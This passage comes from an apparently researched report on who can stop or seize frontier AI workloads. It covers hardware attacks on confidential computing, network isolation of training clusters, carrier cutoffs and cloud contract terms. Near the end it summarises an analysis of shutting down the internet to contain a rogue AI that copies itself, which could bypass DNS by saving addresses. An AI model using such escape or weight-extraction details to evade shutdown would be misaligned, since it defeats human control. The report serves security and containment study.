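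The proposed defenses require trusting the operator again. Chuang and colleagues describe checks that a machine is in a known cloud provider's data center, and lists of approved processors in secure locations. *TEE Anchor* proposes that an organization vouch for its machines. Intel suggests that platform owners prove which machines they control, and advises anyone relying on a platform to understand its physical protection. These measures work well against a stranger who runs a server at home and claims that it is secure. They do less against the cloud operator, because it is the one vouching for the machines. An approved list would at least stop the operator from using a key taken from a processor elsewhere, and would force it to work on a machine that the lab knows about.

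Confidential computing still narrows the threat. Without it, one administrator with the right account might be able to copy the weights from memory remotely. To get around it, the operator needs someone on site, special hardware and control of the host software. These requirements make a lone rogue employee much less likely to succeed, but a company that has decided to steal the model can arrange all three.

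### Attacks that need no physical access

*Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes how researchers extracted the root secret of AMD's EPYC Milan processors using only software, without opening the server. They ran their own code on the processor's security chip, then read the secret through a flaw in the access controls for its fuses. The processor derives its attestation keys from this secret, so anyone who has it could make a machine with outdated, vulnerable firmware look fully updated. Milan dates from 2021, and the result may not apply to later processors. A lab can reduce this risk by refusing to send its key to a Milan server.

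According to a timeline on the blog Unmitigated Risk, Google found in February 2025 that AMD processors also used an insecure method to check the signatures on microcode, the processor's internal instructions. An attacker could use this flaw to load malicious microcode underneath a protected virtual machine.

The 2026 Rowhammer attacks on GPUs don't show that anyone can break NVIDIA's confidential computing this way, because the vulnerable cards predate it. Rowhammer attacks read certain rows of a memory chip so often that bits flip in neighboring rows. *GPUBreach* (2026) describes using them to gain higher privileges on a GPU. *GPUThor* (2026) extends the method to GPUs with error correction, which is supposed to repair flipped bits. It worked on workstation cards from the A4000 to the A6000, which use GDDR6 memory. None of the other GPUs that the researchers rented from cloud providers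 had any bit flips, though they note that a more sophisticated attack might cause some.

Reading the GPU's own memory directly would be more serious. Jain, Go and Mahajan (2026) write in *CloakLM* that confidential computing on Hopper and Blackwell controls access to this memory but leaves the weights in it unencrypted. *Confidential LLM Inference* had reported that Blackwell encrypts the memory, so this is disputed. Jain and colleagues argue that hardware probing could recover the weights, but they didn't demonstrate it. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* excludes this kind of attack from its threat model because opening the package is difficult and will probably destroy the chip. The processor's memory modules are a much easier target for now.

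CloakLM is a software defense that scatters the weights across the GPU's memory so that a raw copy is hard to reassemble. Its designers assume the host operating system and hypervisor are trustworthy, so it would hinder an intruder or another customer more than it would hinder a cloud operator that runs the hypervisor.

### Trust in the verifier

A tenant that checks attestation reports relies on NVIDIA, which makes the chip, signs its firmware and, by default, runs the service that verifies the reports. A tenant that runs the verification itself still needs information from NVIDIA. In the procedure that *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reconstructs, the verifier checks with an NVIDIA server that each certificate is still valid, then downloads NVIDIA's list of correct firmware measurements. An operator can't easily interfere with these checks. The verifier ignores the root certificate that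 the GPU's driver supplies and uses its own copy, so even a compromised driver can't substitute a false one.

Attestation gives NVIDIA a form of control that it doesn't have over ordinary GPUs. If NVIDIA revoked a GPU's certificate, a lab following the standard procedure would refuse to send its key to that GPU. The chip would still work, and the cloud operator could rent it to someone who doesn't use attestation. Workloads already running would probably continue, since NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* describes attestation as typically a one-time check at the start. After the next restart, the lab would have to find other GPUs or skip the check.

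NVIDIA could also approve bad firmware, whether by mistake or under pressure. Because most of the code is secret, *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* examined the system by intercepting messages between the driver and the GPU. The paper could not determine how CUDA, the NVIDIA software that runs programs on the GPU, protects its data transfers. A tenant therefore has no practical way to check for itself what the approved measurements stand for.

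### Software that passes the check

Software can match its expected measurements and still have flaws. The first public audit of Intel's TDX, in February 2026, found five flaws, according to a presentation by the cloud software company Nutanix. Finding them lets Intel fix them, but the affected software had already been protecting customers' data.

Services that sell protected inference may also leak prompts. In a test that became public in November 2026, the security researcher HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) reports that OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests to many AI providers, then disconnected three of them. One was apparently Phala, which runs only protected inference. This doesn't mean that anyone broke the encryption, because a program inside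 a protected machine can pass attestation and still log prompts, and a prompt may also leak elsewhere on its way. Attestation helps against such logging only if somebody reads the code and compares its fingerprint with the one in the attestation report.

### What the operator keeps if the encryption holds

Encryption doesn't stop the operator from switching the servers off. The operator can also refuse to schedule the lab's virtual machines on GPUs that support confidential mode. If the lab has no alternative, it must either run its workloads unprotected or not run them.

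The operator also sees metadata, information about the workload other than its contents. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* found that on an H100 in confidential mode, the contents of the driver's commands to the GPU were encrypted but most of the accompanying data was not. The host could follow the progress of these commands and possibly reorder, repeat or drop some of them. Large memory transfers through the GPU's control processor took measurably longer than small ones, which could reveal their size. When the researchers read through the GPU's control registers (small storage locations for its settings and status), 1,042 of about 4.2 million positions still returned data. NVIDIA hasn't documented what most registers do, so it's unclear how much these reveal. The tests covered a single GPU of an older generation and didn't recover any weights or prompts. The researchers reported their findings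 to NVIDIA.

### Who uses it for frontier models

By late 2026, several AI companies had deployed confidential computing or something close to it, but all the uses in the table are for inference.

| Company | What it protects | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini requests involving personal data | In use |
| Apple | Siri requests that it processes in the cloud | In use |
| Cohere | Inference for business customers | In use, according to the company |
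| Phala, NEAR AI and Venice | Inference, as a selling point | In use on a small scale |
| OpenAI | Requests from business customers | Closed test |
| Anthropic | Inference | Published design |

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the test of Private Inference on November 25, 2026, according to *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026), a Russian news report. The head of the project called it a first stage and said the company was preparing more computing capacity for it. OpenAI hasn't given a launch date. A related feature that began rolling out in September checks requests for signs of misuse without OpenAI keeping the customer's data. A company that can't read its customers' prompts needs something like this to catch abuse.

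Cohere, a Canadian AI company, added confidential computing to its Model Vault service in September. Cohere says neither it nor the cloud provider can see customers' data (Kerner, 2026, *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*). Cohere plans to publish the software that serves the models so that independent auditors can check whether it records or leaks anything. Until then, customers must rely mostly on Cohere's description of what the attested software does.

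Confidential computing still protects only a small share of inference. Jain and colleagues wrote in June 2026 that most inference ran without it, and attributed this to a delay of roughly 10% to 20%. Asad and Grunseid measured a much smaller slowdown for well-adapted inference on Blackwell, so speed is becoming a weaker reason not to use it. Miller estimates that the providers who run protected inference carry at most 0.5% of OpenRouter's roughly 25 trillion tokens a day, or about 125 billion. OpenRouter is only one marketplace, and this figure doesn't include Google's or Apple's own systems.

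Most of these services are marketed as protecting customers' prompts, even from the AI company. The same hardware can also be used to hide a lab's weights from the cloud operator. If OpenAI runs Private Inference on rented servers, the cloud operator has the physical access that TEE.fail requires, and the secrecy of both the prompts and the weights depends on the operator not using that access.

Vendors advertise confidential training, but no leading developer appears to have reported using it for a frontier model. Google announced confidential machines with H100 GPUs for training and inference in May 2025, according to the timeline on Unmitigated Risk, but NVIDIA's Grace-based Blackwell racks can't do confidential training. A lab's checkpoints and weights are therefore probably least protected while it is training the model, unless it owns the machines.

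## Networks inside and between data centers

The lab's 13,300 servers can train a model only while they exchange results, so whoever runs the network between them can halt training without access to the servers. An AI data center uses three kinds of network. The cluster network joins the GPUs at one site, links between sites let several sites work on the same training run, and the public internet connects the site to its users and remote staff. The table gives approximate speeds in each direction and splits the cluster network into its two parts.

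| Network | Typical speed | Who can usually cut it |
|---|---|---|
| Cluster, inside a rack (NVLink) | 7,200 Gbit/s per GPU | Cloud operator |
| Cluster, between racks | 800 Gbit/s per GPU | Cloud operator |
| Between sites | About 30,000 Gbit/s per pair of optical fibers | Owner of the fiber, or whoever runs the equipment at either end |
| Public internet | 100 Gbit/s per port, often with several ports | Carriers and the cloud operator |

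Together, the lab's 53,000 GPUs can send about 42 million Gbit/s into the network between the racks. In inference, they would produce only 1.7 Gbit/s of text, a small fraction of what one internet port can carry.

### How a cluster admits and isolates machines

Large clusters connect their racks with either Ethernet or InfiniBand, a type of network also common in supercomputers. On InfiniBand, a central program called the subnet manager decides which machines may communicate. When someone plugs in a server, the subnet manager reads the hardware identifier of its network card and can ignore the server if it isn't on the operator's list of expected machines. Otherwise, it gives the card an address, works out routes to it and assigns it to one or more partitions, which are groups of machines that may exchange data.

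Each partition has a 16-bit key. Fifteen of the bits identify the partition, and the last shows whether the machine is a full member or a limited one that can communicate only with full members. Every packet carries a key, and the receiving card or the switch next to it discards any packet whose key isn't in its table. An operator can isolate a server by removing it from the partition. The server stays on and keeps the contents of its memory, but the network discards its packets.

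A tenant can't undo this from its own machine. According to NVIDIA, which sells most of this equipment, servers can't choose their own partitions, and the network card's firmware can block even a bare-metal tenant from sending management commands. But the operator has to set up this protection, because NVIDIA's management software by default makes every server's port a full member of one shared partition.

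Operators can automate the assignments. NVIDIA's *Configuring InfiniBand Partitions* describes software that lets tenants create partitions and attach their own servers to them. Every 60 seconds by default, a monitoring program compares the recorded assignments with the network's actual state, adds missing servers and removes any that no longer belong. Operators, but not tenants, can also use an emergency command to remove a server directly. But the monitor reverses changes made outside the system, so an operator would probably have to alter the recorded assignments as well to keep a lab isolated. The software gives a server to a new customer only after the monitor confirms that the server has left its old partitions.

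On Ethernet, the DPU in each server does the same job, as NVIDIA's *Network Isolation* explains. NVLink has its own partitions, which the switches' control software manages. An operator can use them to divide a rack's GPUs among several tenants, but NVIDIA warns that changing the partitions disrupts workloads and advises scheduling maintenance time for it.

### Why losing one server stalls a run

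GPUs combine their results through collective operations. In the most common one, each GPU contributes its own numbers and receives the total, so none can finish until all have contributed. If one server drops off the network, the others wait until their software times out.

Restarting after a fault can waste more time than the fault itself. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes how all the GPUs in a training run at Meta normally have to reload the last checkpoint and reconnect to one another, because the communication software fixes its list of participants at the start. Reconnecting took 17 seconds with 16,000 GPUs and about 200 seconds with 98,000, where the whole recovery took up to 10 minutes. Meta's engineers estimated that 100,000 GPUs would suffer a failure every 18 minutes, which would leave 8 minutes (44%) for useful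 work.

Link failures are frequent in a large cluster even when each link is very reliable. *MCCL* (2026) cites an estimate that assumes each link between a server and its switch lasts five years on average, or about 43,800 hours. At that rate, one of 100,000 links would fail about every 26 minutes, and one of the lab's 53,000 links about every 50 minutes. On a Meta run with about 32,000 GPUs, switches and cables caused only 5% of the interruptions, while faulty GPU memory caused 23%.

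Better communication software can keep a job running through some of these faults. *An Efficient, Reliable and Observable Collective Communication Library* (2025) describes a test in which engineers shut a network port for 15 seconds. After a short wait, their software moved the traffic to a second port. In a separate test, a job training a 70-billion-parameter model kept almost all its speed. NVIDIA's standard library hung when a link failed for longer than the hardware keeps retrying. A backup port protects against a broken cable, but an operator can still close both ports.

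An operator could also slow a run without stopping it. *NVIDIA Spectrum-X* (2026) simulated a network card losing a link in a cluster of 256,000 GPUs. Collective operations took 53% longer if the network needed 100 milliseconds to route around the fault, and 260% longer if it needed 300 milliseconds. Engineers call faults that leave equipment apparently working "gray failures", and *Mycroft* (2025) describes runs that halt without any obvious alert. A tenant might therefore mistake deliberate interference for bad hardware. Meta built a tool that identified the right server in 97.8% of about 1,500 faults its engineers had planted. A similar tool could show the tenant which server had the problem, but not whether the operator had caused it on purpose.

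Salpekar and colleagues also redesigned training so that one failure stops fewer machines. They divided the cluster into replicas, groups of thousands of GPUs that each train on different data and combine their results at the end of every step. When a server fails, only its replica restarts while the others continue. On 98,000 GPUs this cut the delay from 10 minutes to 3 and raised the share of useful time to 80%. They found no significant loss of quality in the trained model, but extrapolated that result from runs on 256 GPUs.

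If the lab trained this way, isolating a single server would slow the run but not stop it. To stop it, an operator would have to isolate a server in every replica or cut the connections between replicas. Either is easy for the party that controls the whole network, but harder for an intruder who has reached only a few machines.

### Links between sites

The owner of a campus usually owns the fiber between its buildings. To connect distant sites, a company can lay its own cable, lease unused strands (dark fiber) from a carrier, or buy a connection that the carrier runs. The carrier can remotely switch off a connection it runs. To stop traffic on leased strands, it has to unplug or cut them, or switch off any amplifiers it runs along the route. The US carrier Lumen announced about $8.5 billion in contracts for private fiber networks in 2024, largely with big technology companies expanding for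 AI.

Some of the largest training runs depend on links between data centers. OpenAI said it trained GPT-4.5 across multiple data centers at the same time, and Google said the same of Gemini 2.5 Pro. In November 2025 Microsoft announced that a dedicated network would let its new AI sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta work on the same job.

Distance and extra switches add delay. In Meta's cluster, which spans several nearby buildings, messages between GPUs in different buildings take 30 times as long as messages within a rack. Meta therefore keeps each replica inside one building, where its GPUs can exchange data constantly, and sends only the combined results between buildings. The links between buildings have about a third of the capacity needed for every GPU to send at full speed.

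At two bytes per parameter, each site training the trillion-parameter model would send about 2 TB per exchange. This takes about half a second over one fully used pair of fibers at 30,000 Gbit/s, but 160 seconds at 100 Gbit/s, which is eight times as long as an entire training step in Meta's cluster. A run that exchanges results at every step therefore needs fast private links, and a carrier that cut them could stall the run even if every GPU still worked.

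### Colossus 1

SpaceX, the rocket company that acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI in 2026, planned to train its most advanced models on three campuses as one cluster, according to Ludlow (2026) in *SpaceX Rented Out Computing After Own Teams Had Trouble Using It* (Bloomberg, June 12). It reportedly ran into delays when it connected Colossus 1, in Memphis, to two sites more than 10 miles away, and aging network equipment made the problem worse. Colossus 1 also contained several generations of NVIDIA chips, so faster chips would have had to wait for slower ones. SpaceX leased the site's full capacity to Anthropic, which uses it for inference, according to Tom's Hardware.

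Ludlow relied on unnamed people familiar with the matter, and SpaceX didn't respond to his request for comment. He doesn't separate the effect of the network from that of the mixed chips. Distance alone probably wasn't the obstacle, because light crosses 10 miles of fiber in about 80 microseconds, which hardly matters for an exchange that happens once per step. Older or slower links are more likely to blame. SpaceX also had a financial reason to lease the site, because it was preparing to sell shares to the public and could show investors the new revenue.

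Even so, the case is good evidence that controlling working GPUs isn't always enough to use them for a particular job. Someone who took over the lab's servers could run inference on them, or train a model within the hall, but might not be able to add them to a training run elsewhere.

### Training with less communication

Some training methods need much less capacity between sites. In the best-known family, DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their changes. If the lab's sites exchanged 2 TB every 100 steps instead of every step, and spread each transfer over the 2,000 seconds in between, each site would need to send only 8 Gbit/s.

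In January 2025 Google researchers reported that a version called Streaming DiLoCo cut the required bandwidth about 100-fold, with similar quality, on models with billions of parameters. In 2026 Google DeepMind trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over connections of 2 to 5 Gbit/s. Its method, Decoupled DiLoCo, also let different generations of Google's chips work on the same run, which would have helped at Colossus 1. The same year, the Covenant project trained a 72-billion-parameter model on about 1.1 trillion tokens, using volunteers' machines connected over the public internet.

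These methods give a carrier less power over a training run. A run that needs only a few gigabits per second can switch to another carrier or an ordinary internet connection, and each site can keep working for a while with no link at all. The methods also make it easier to combine scattered machines, including machines that someone has taken over. The cloud operator keeps its control over a site's cluster network, because the GPUs within each site still communicate constantly. The models in these demonstrations were much smaller than the fictional lab's, so the results don't show how well the methods would work at that scale.

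### How the public internet reaches a model

The internet is made up of many separately run networks, each controlling blocks of numerical addresses. Networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to announce which blocks they can reach to neighboring networks, which pass the information on. A data center typically pays one or more carriers to announce its addresses to the rest of the internet. Networks can also agree to exchange traffic directly (peering), often at exchange points where many of them have equipment in the same building.

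When a program contacts a model at a name such as "api.example.com", it first looks up the matching numerical address in the domain name system (DNS). Computers involved in the lookup store the answer for a set time, from minutes to a day or more.

A carrier can cut users off by closing the data center's port, by no longer announcing its addresses, or by discarding traffic to them. The company that manages the model's domain name can remove its DNS record, although users whose computers have a saved copy of the record can still connect until that copy expires. The GPUs stay on after any of these actions, and the model stays in memory, ready to answer requests that no longer reach it.

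A carrier can usually block traffic that it cannot read. Users' connections to AI services are normally encrypted, so the carrier sees which addresses exchange data, when and how much, but not the prompts or answers. Many services can share an address, so a carrier may be unable to block one model without blocking others.

On October 4, 2021, a mistaken maintenance command disconnected Facebook's data centers from one another and from the internet, although the buildings still had power. Facebook's DNS servers could no longer reach the data centers, so they stopped announcing their own addresses, and nobody could find the company's services. With fewer requests to handle, individual data centers used tens of megawatts less electricity. Engineers had lost their usual remote access, and security checks slowed them when they went to the buildings. Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp were down for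 about six hours.

### What still works when each network fails

| Network lost | Training at one site | Training across sites | Inference for remote users | Remote administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cluster network | Stops | Stops, or continues at the other sites | Continues for models that fit in one rack, if users' requests arrive over another network | Continues over the management network |
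| Links between sites | Continues | Stalls, or continues separately for a while | Continues | Usually continues |
| Public internet | Continues until it needs something from outside | Continues over private links | Ends | Ends without a private line |

A training run can continue without the internet if its data, checkpoints and scheduling software are all in the building. If the servers read training data from another company's storage, the run stops once they have used the data they already copied.

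The lab's engineers would also be unable to fix faults remotely. On Meta's 32,000-GPU run, numerical errors caused 5.5% of interruptions and often needed manual investigation. At Meta's estimated failure rate for 100,000 GPUs, a run on the lab's 53,000 GPUs would be interrupted about every 34 minutes, and by a numerical error about every ten hours. Automatic restarts might handle the other failures, but an unattended run would probably stop or produce a damaged model within days. The lab could send engineers to the site if the facility operator let them in.

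Inference for users elsewhere stops as soon as the data center loses its internet connection. Losing the connection also blocks the most obvious route for copying out the weights, so a lab that suspects a theft may cut it deliberately.

### Russia and the Red Sea

On March 4, 2022, eight days after Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the US carrier Cogent began disconnecting its Russian customers, including the state-controlled carrier Rostelecom and the search company Yandex. Cogent cited sanctions and the security situation, and its chief executive said he didn't want attackers to use its network. Lumen, another major supplier of international connections to Russia, announced its own withdrawal a few days later.

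Both companies made the decision themselves, and Cogent gave very little notice. Russia stayed online because other foreign carriers continued to serve it, but its networks had less capacity and fewer alternatives if another carrier left. A data center with several carriers is similarly protected if one withdraws, provided their cables don't run through the same trench.

Accidental damage shows how well large networks adapt. On September 6, 2025, several undersea cables failed in the Red Sea, which carries much of the traffic between Europe and Asia. Internet connections slowed in countries including Pakistan, India and the United Arab Emirates. Microsoft warned Azure cloud customers of longer delays on traffic through the Middle East, rerouted the traffic and said that evening that it no longer saw problems.

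A detour that adds a tenth of a second makes little difference to someone chatting with an AI model, but it would severely slow a training run that exchanges data between two continents thousands of times a minute. Rerouting therefore protects inference better than it protects conventional training across distant sites. Rerouting also works only while another path exists, so the carriers that serve a single building have more power over that building than the owner of any one long-distance cable has.

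### Shutting down the internet to stop an AI

Vermeer, the RAND scientist who suggested cutting power to a single data center, also told USA TODAY that blocking its internet access could work. He is much less optimistic about stopping an AI that has already spread around the world. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) considers whether the United States could shut down the whole internet to stop such an AI from copying itself and coordinating its copies.

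One of the three methods he examines is for the largest carriers to withdraw all their BGP routes at once, which would make most of the internet unreachable. The US government would need to control nearly all of these carriers at the same time, and many are based in other countries. Automatic safeguards might also reverse the withdrawals.

Disabling DNS looks more manageable, because only 12 organizations run its 13 root servers, the top of the naming system, and nine of those organizations are headquartered in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, as stored copies of DNS records expired. But an AI could save the numerical addresses it needs and connect without DNS.

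The third method is to disconnect cables and exchange points. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables could disrupt a significant majority of traffic. Private connections, satellites and smaller exchange points would remain. By one count, there are more than 1,500 exchange points. There are also over 600 active or planned undersea cables.

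Vermeer calls his analysis preliminary. It relies on reasoning about how the internet works because nobody can test a global shutdown. He assumes a very capable AI, which makes workarounds more likely, and he leaves out local measures such as cutting a data center's power. He argues that even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and that people would then have to find and remove its copies without using the internet to coordinate.

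## Contracts against technical control

The lab in the fictional case controls no breakers, BMCs or carrier equipment, and its only contract is with the cloud operator. A contract can make opening a breaker expensive, give the lab time to prepare, and give a court grounds to order the power back on, but it can't physically prevent anyone from opening the breaker. Its promises limit when the party with technical control may lawfully stop the workload, while its suspension clause gives that party advance permission to stop it.

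A contract can also give the customer some technical control. A lab that negotiates for the BMC passwords, or for servers whose disk keys only it holds, has protection it can enforce without going to court. Most customers are too small to win such terms, and a lab that wins them still depends on whoever controls the circuit breakers.

### What the large clouds' terms allow

Amazon's standard customer agreement lets AWS suspend an account immediately upon notice if the customer hasn't paid, or if its use poses a security risk, could expose Amazon to liability or breaches the agreement. Amazon can also end the agreement without a reason with 30 days' notice. It then keeps the customer's data for another 30 days, and a customer that has paid its bills can retrieve it.

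Google Cloud's terms give a customer that violates the acceptable use policy 24 hours to fix the problem before Google may suspend the service. Google can suspend it immediately if it believes the customer is endangering other users or that the law requires a suspension. Microsoft promises to suspend no more than is reasonably necessary and to give notice first, unless it believes it has to act immediately. Large customers negotiate their own terms, which are rarely public.

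The operator is the first to decide whether one of these conditions applies, so the notice periods mainly protect customers who haven't been accused of anything. Parler, the social network that Amazon suspended in January 2021, argued in court that Amazon owed it 30 days to fix any breach. The judge found that the agreement also allowed Amazon to suspend a customer in breach immediately, and that Parler hadn't denied being in breach. Parler had also conceded that money could make up for much of the harm, which weakened its case for an emergency order. It sued the day after it went offline and lost its motion for the order ten days later.

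### Leases, licenses and services

A lease gives the tenant exclusive possession of a defined space for a set time. The tenant holds an interest in the property, so a landlord usually has to go to court to remove the tenant early. A license to occupy is only permission to be there. If the owner withdraws it, even wrongfully, the occupant can often claim money but has a much weaker claim to stay. Many colocation contracts are labeled licenses for this reason, though a court may disregard the label. In *Street v Mountford* (1985), Britain's highest court held that exclusive possession for a term at a rent normally creates a lease, whatever the parties call it.

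Whether a customer has a lease or a license can decide if it keeps the data hall when the owner goes bankrupt. Under US bankruptcy law, a tenant whose bankrupt landlord rejects the lease can generally stay for the rest of the term, but a customer with only a license has no such right.

Even a lease protects a tenant's possession of the space better than its electricity supply. In Texas, a commercial landlord may not cut off a utility that the tenant pays for directly, except for repairs, construction or an emergency. A data center tenant usually buys its electricity through the landlord, so this rule wouldn't cover it. To be protected, the tenant needs a contract that promises uninterrupted power and lists the only grounds for cutting it.

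A lab that rents bare metal buys a service and never occupies the building, so it has neither a lease nor a license. If the cloud operator stops paying rent and the facility operator locks that company out, the lab loses its machines because of a dispute it isn't part of. Commercial subtenants face the same problem, and they sometimes ask the building's owner for a non-disturbance agreement, a promise to honor their occupancy if the main lease ends. A lab could ask for a similar promise to keep its racks powered as long as it pays.

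### What a customer can get, and how fast

A customer whose service stops can seek service credits, damages or an order to restore service. Service credits are automatic discounts for outages. Damages are money that a court or arbitrator awards for the loss after deciding who was at fault. An order to restore service requires the operator to switch the machines back on, and a judge can issue a temporary one before deciding the case.

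Service credits are designed to compensate customers for accidental outages. Amazon's agreement for its virtual servers refunds 10% of a month's charges if uptime falls below 99.99%, 30% below 99%, and 100% below 95% (more than 36 hours of downtime in a 30-day month). At the assumed price of $4 per GPU-hour, the lab's monthly bill is about $153 million, and under those terms the operator would have to credit the full amount after a two-day failure. But the agreement excludes outages that result from Amazon suspending the customer under its terms, so an operator that deliberately cut off the lab might owe no credit.

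Standard terms also limit damages. Amazon's terms exclude lost profits and cap its total liability at what the customer paid for the service in the previous 12 months. For the lab, that cap would be about $1.9 billion. A lab that lost its lead over a competitor because of a halted run would find it hard to recover damages, since its loss would be mostly future profits.

| Lever | How fast it works | What the contract offers | How long that takes |
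|---|---|---|---|
| Breaker or BMC | Seconds to minutes | An order to restore service | Days to weeks |
| Account suspension | Minutes | A chance to fix the breach, or an order to restore service | A day if the operator accepts the fix, otherwise days to weeks |
| Deleting disks or keys | Minutes, or after a waiting period | Damages, up to any cap | Often years |
| Ending the agreement with notice | 30 to 90 days | Nothing, if the notice is valid | The notice period is the protection |
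| Accidental outage | At once | Service credits | A later bill |

Rhodium, the bitcoin miner whose host cut its power in November 2023, obtained a court order after eight days. If the lab also waited eight days, it would lose about 10 million GPU-hours, worth $41 million. The order would then help only if the operator obeyed it, it survived any appeal (Rhodium's didn't) and the lab's servers still held its data. Rhodium waited about a year for a ruling that its contracts were in force and two years for its settlement. Arbitration can be faster. Under the International Chamber of Commerce's rules, an emergency arbitrator normally has 15 days to decide.

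A judge will usually order an operator to resume service only if money couldn't make up for the damage. An AI lab may have a better argument than Parler did, because it couldn't get a comparable cluster within a week at any price. But courts dislike supervising long technical relationships, and an operator forced to provide service can do it very badly.

### SpaceX and Anthropic

SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on June 1 for its stock market listing, describes "Cloud Services Agreements" with Anthropic for about 325,000 NVIDIA GPUs at Colossus and Colossus II. SpaceX owns and operates both sites, so it has the facility operator's means of control and, as the cloud supplier, probably most of the cloud operator's too. Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data. It agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, or nearly $45 billion in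 all, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026).

The exit clause makes the 2029 date much less firm than it looks. According to the first public version of SpaceX's prospectus, dated May 20 and quoted on the software developer Simon Willison's blog (2026), either party could end the agreements on 90 days' notice. Under the June 1 version, neither party could give that notice during the first three months.

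Between the two filings, SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, wrote on X that SpaceX "has not committed to leasing Colossus for years" and that the deal was a "180-day lease" with 90 days' notice on either side thereafter, according to Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*. Three months plus 90 days' notice comes to about 180 days, so he may have been describing the prospectus loosely. Read literally, his "thereafter" would put the earliest exit about three months later than the prospectus does. Although Musk called it a lease, the contract is for a service, so Anthropic probably has none of a tenant's rights over the hall.

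In a post quoted in Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Says Anthropic-SpaceX Deal Is Short-Term*, Musk wrote that SpaceX had requested the short term "as I thought we might need the compute back at some point". He had warned that SpaceX could pull back if capacity became "super tight", according to Stocktwits' *Elon Musk Warns SpaceX Could Pull Back Anthropic’s $45B AI Compute Deal*. The prospectus states more mildly that the structure lets SpaceX move the capacity to its own projects if it needs to.

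Anthropic obtained more protection against cancellation in the following months, but at a much higher price. Its registration statement of October 26 describes several agreements that the companies signed and amended between May and October. Neither side can cancel during the initial periods, which end in January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under another. After that, the 90-day clause applies again.

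| Source | First possible notice | Earliest end | Monthly payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| SpaceX's filing, June 1, 2026 | About August 2026 | About November 2026 | $1.25 billion |
| Anthropic's filing, October 26, 2026 | January and March 2027 | April to June 2027 | About $3.1 billion once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, expected in December 2026 |

The last row gives a range because the filing names months but not days. *Anthropic and SpaceX* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), a newsletter post comparing the two companies' filings, puts the earliest exits at early April and the end of May. *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (Infobae, 2026) puts them at the end of April and the end of June. Anthropic could pay up to $120.5 billion by 2029 if neither party leaves early. An amended filing of November 10 kept the same terms.

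SpaceX could switch off Anthropic's machines in minutes, so 90 days' notice is a large improvement. Whether it is enough depends on how fast Anthropic could replace them. SpaceX says in its prospectus that it brought the first cluster of Colossus II online in 91 days, which it presents as exceptionally fast, and that the industry benchmark for a new 100 MW site is about two years. Anthropic would therefore need capacity that already exists. PitchBook (2026), an investment research firm, estimated that an emergency move would cost $3 billion to $5 billion, but that was before the agreements grew to their present size. Since Anthropic reportedly uses Colossus 1 for inference, it could shift that work to other suppliers if they have room.

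### Who would lose more

The clause gives both parties the same right, but their positions differ. When SpaceX filed for its listing, staff at the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) asked whether it had considered publishing the Anthropic agreements. Companies must publish contracts on which their business substantially depends. SpaceX replied that it didn't depend on this one, because the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models, and because either side could leave without penalty. Cape Fear Advisors quotes the exchange.

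If that is right, SpaceX would lose little by ending the deal, so it could credibly threaten to leave. But its later accounts suggest it would lose more. A customer listed as "Customer B" supplied 34.5% of its third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion, or about $5 billion. Bloomberg, citing an unnamed source, identified the customer as Anthropic. Even with other buyers waiting, SpaceX would have to move tens of thousands of servers to new customers quickly to avoid a long gap in payments.

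In November, an unconfirmed summary of a meeting between Anthropic and financial analysts circulated on X, claiming that Anthropic's contract with SpaceX wouldn't run past mid-2027. Musk replied that SpaceX would gladly take the capacity back but expected the contract to continue, according to the Chinese news outlet 凤凰网's *马斯克回应Anthropic或不续租SpaceX算力* (2026). IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'* reports that on November 18 he called it highly likely that Anthropic would keep renting and said it wanted much more capacity. As of November 17, Infobae had found no report of a cancellation notice, and the agreements as Anthropic describes them wouldn't yet have allowed one.

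If Musk cut off the SpaceX sites without warning, Anthropic would have to ration its service, but it also runs Claude in other clouds. An abrupt cutoff would probably breach the contract as well. Miami Herald's *Elon Musk says he was wrong about Anthropic* reports that a user on X suggested to Musk in July that he could kill Anthropic by cutting off its computing, which overstates his power.

### The right to reclaim capacity

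SpaceX may have one more way out of the deal. Soon after the deal became public in May, Musk wrote on X that SpaceX would supply compute to AI companies that took the right steps to be good for humanity, and that it reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison (2026) reproduces the post in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, presumes that Musk himself would decide what counts as harm, and calls this a new kind of supply chain risk for Anthropic.

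Nobody has confirmed that the contract contains such a right. Fortune (2026) and Euronews (2026) both noted that the condition wasn't in the press release, and neither could establish whether it was in the agreement. The description of the agreements in SpaceX's prospectus includes the 90-day exit but not the condition. SpaceX argued that it didn't have to file the agreements, so outsiders can't settle the question from its filings.

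A clause like this wouldn't be as unusual as the wording suggests. Amazon's standard terms already let it suspend a customer whose use could expose it to liability, and a contract can include a broad suspension right even if neither party may cancel for a set period. The main difference is that "harm humanity" has no settled legal meaning, so a court would struggle to decide whether SpaceX had used the clause honestly. If the clause doesn't exist, Musk's post still has some effect because he controls the company that can cut the power, but SpaceX would have to either give 90 days' notice, which needs no reason, or breach the contract.

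### Suppliers that are also competitors

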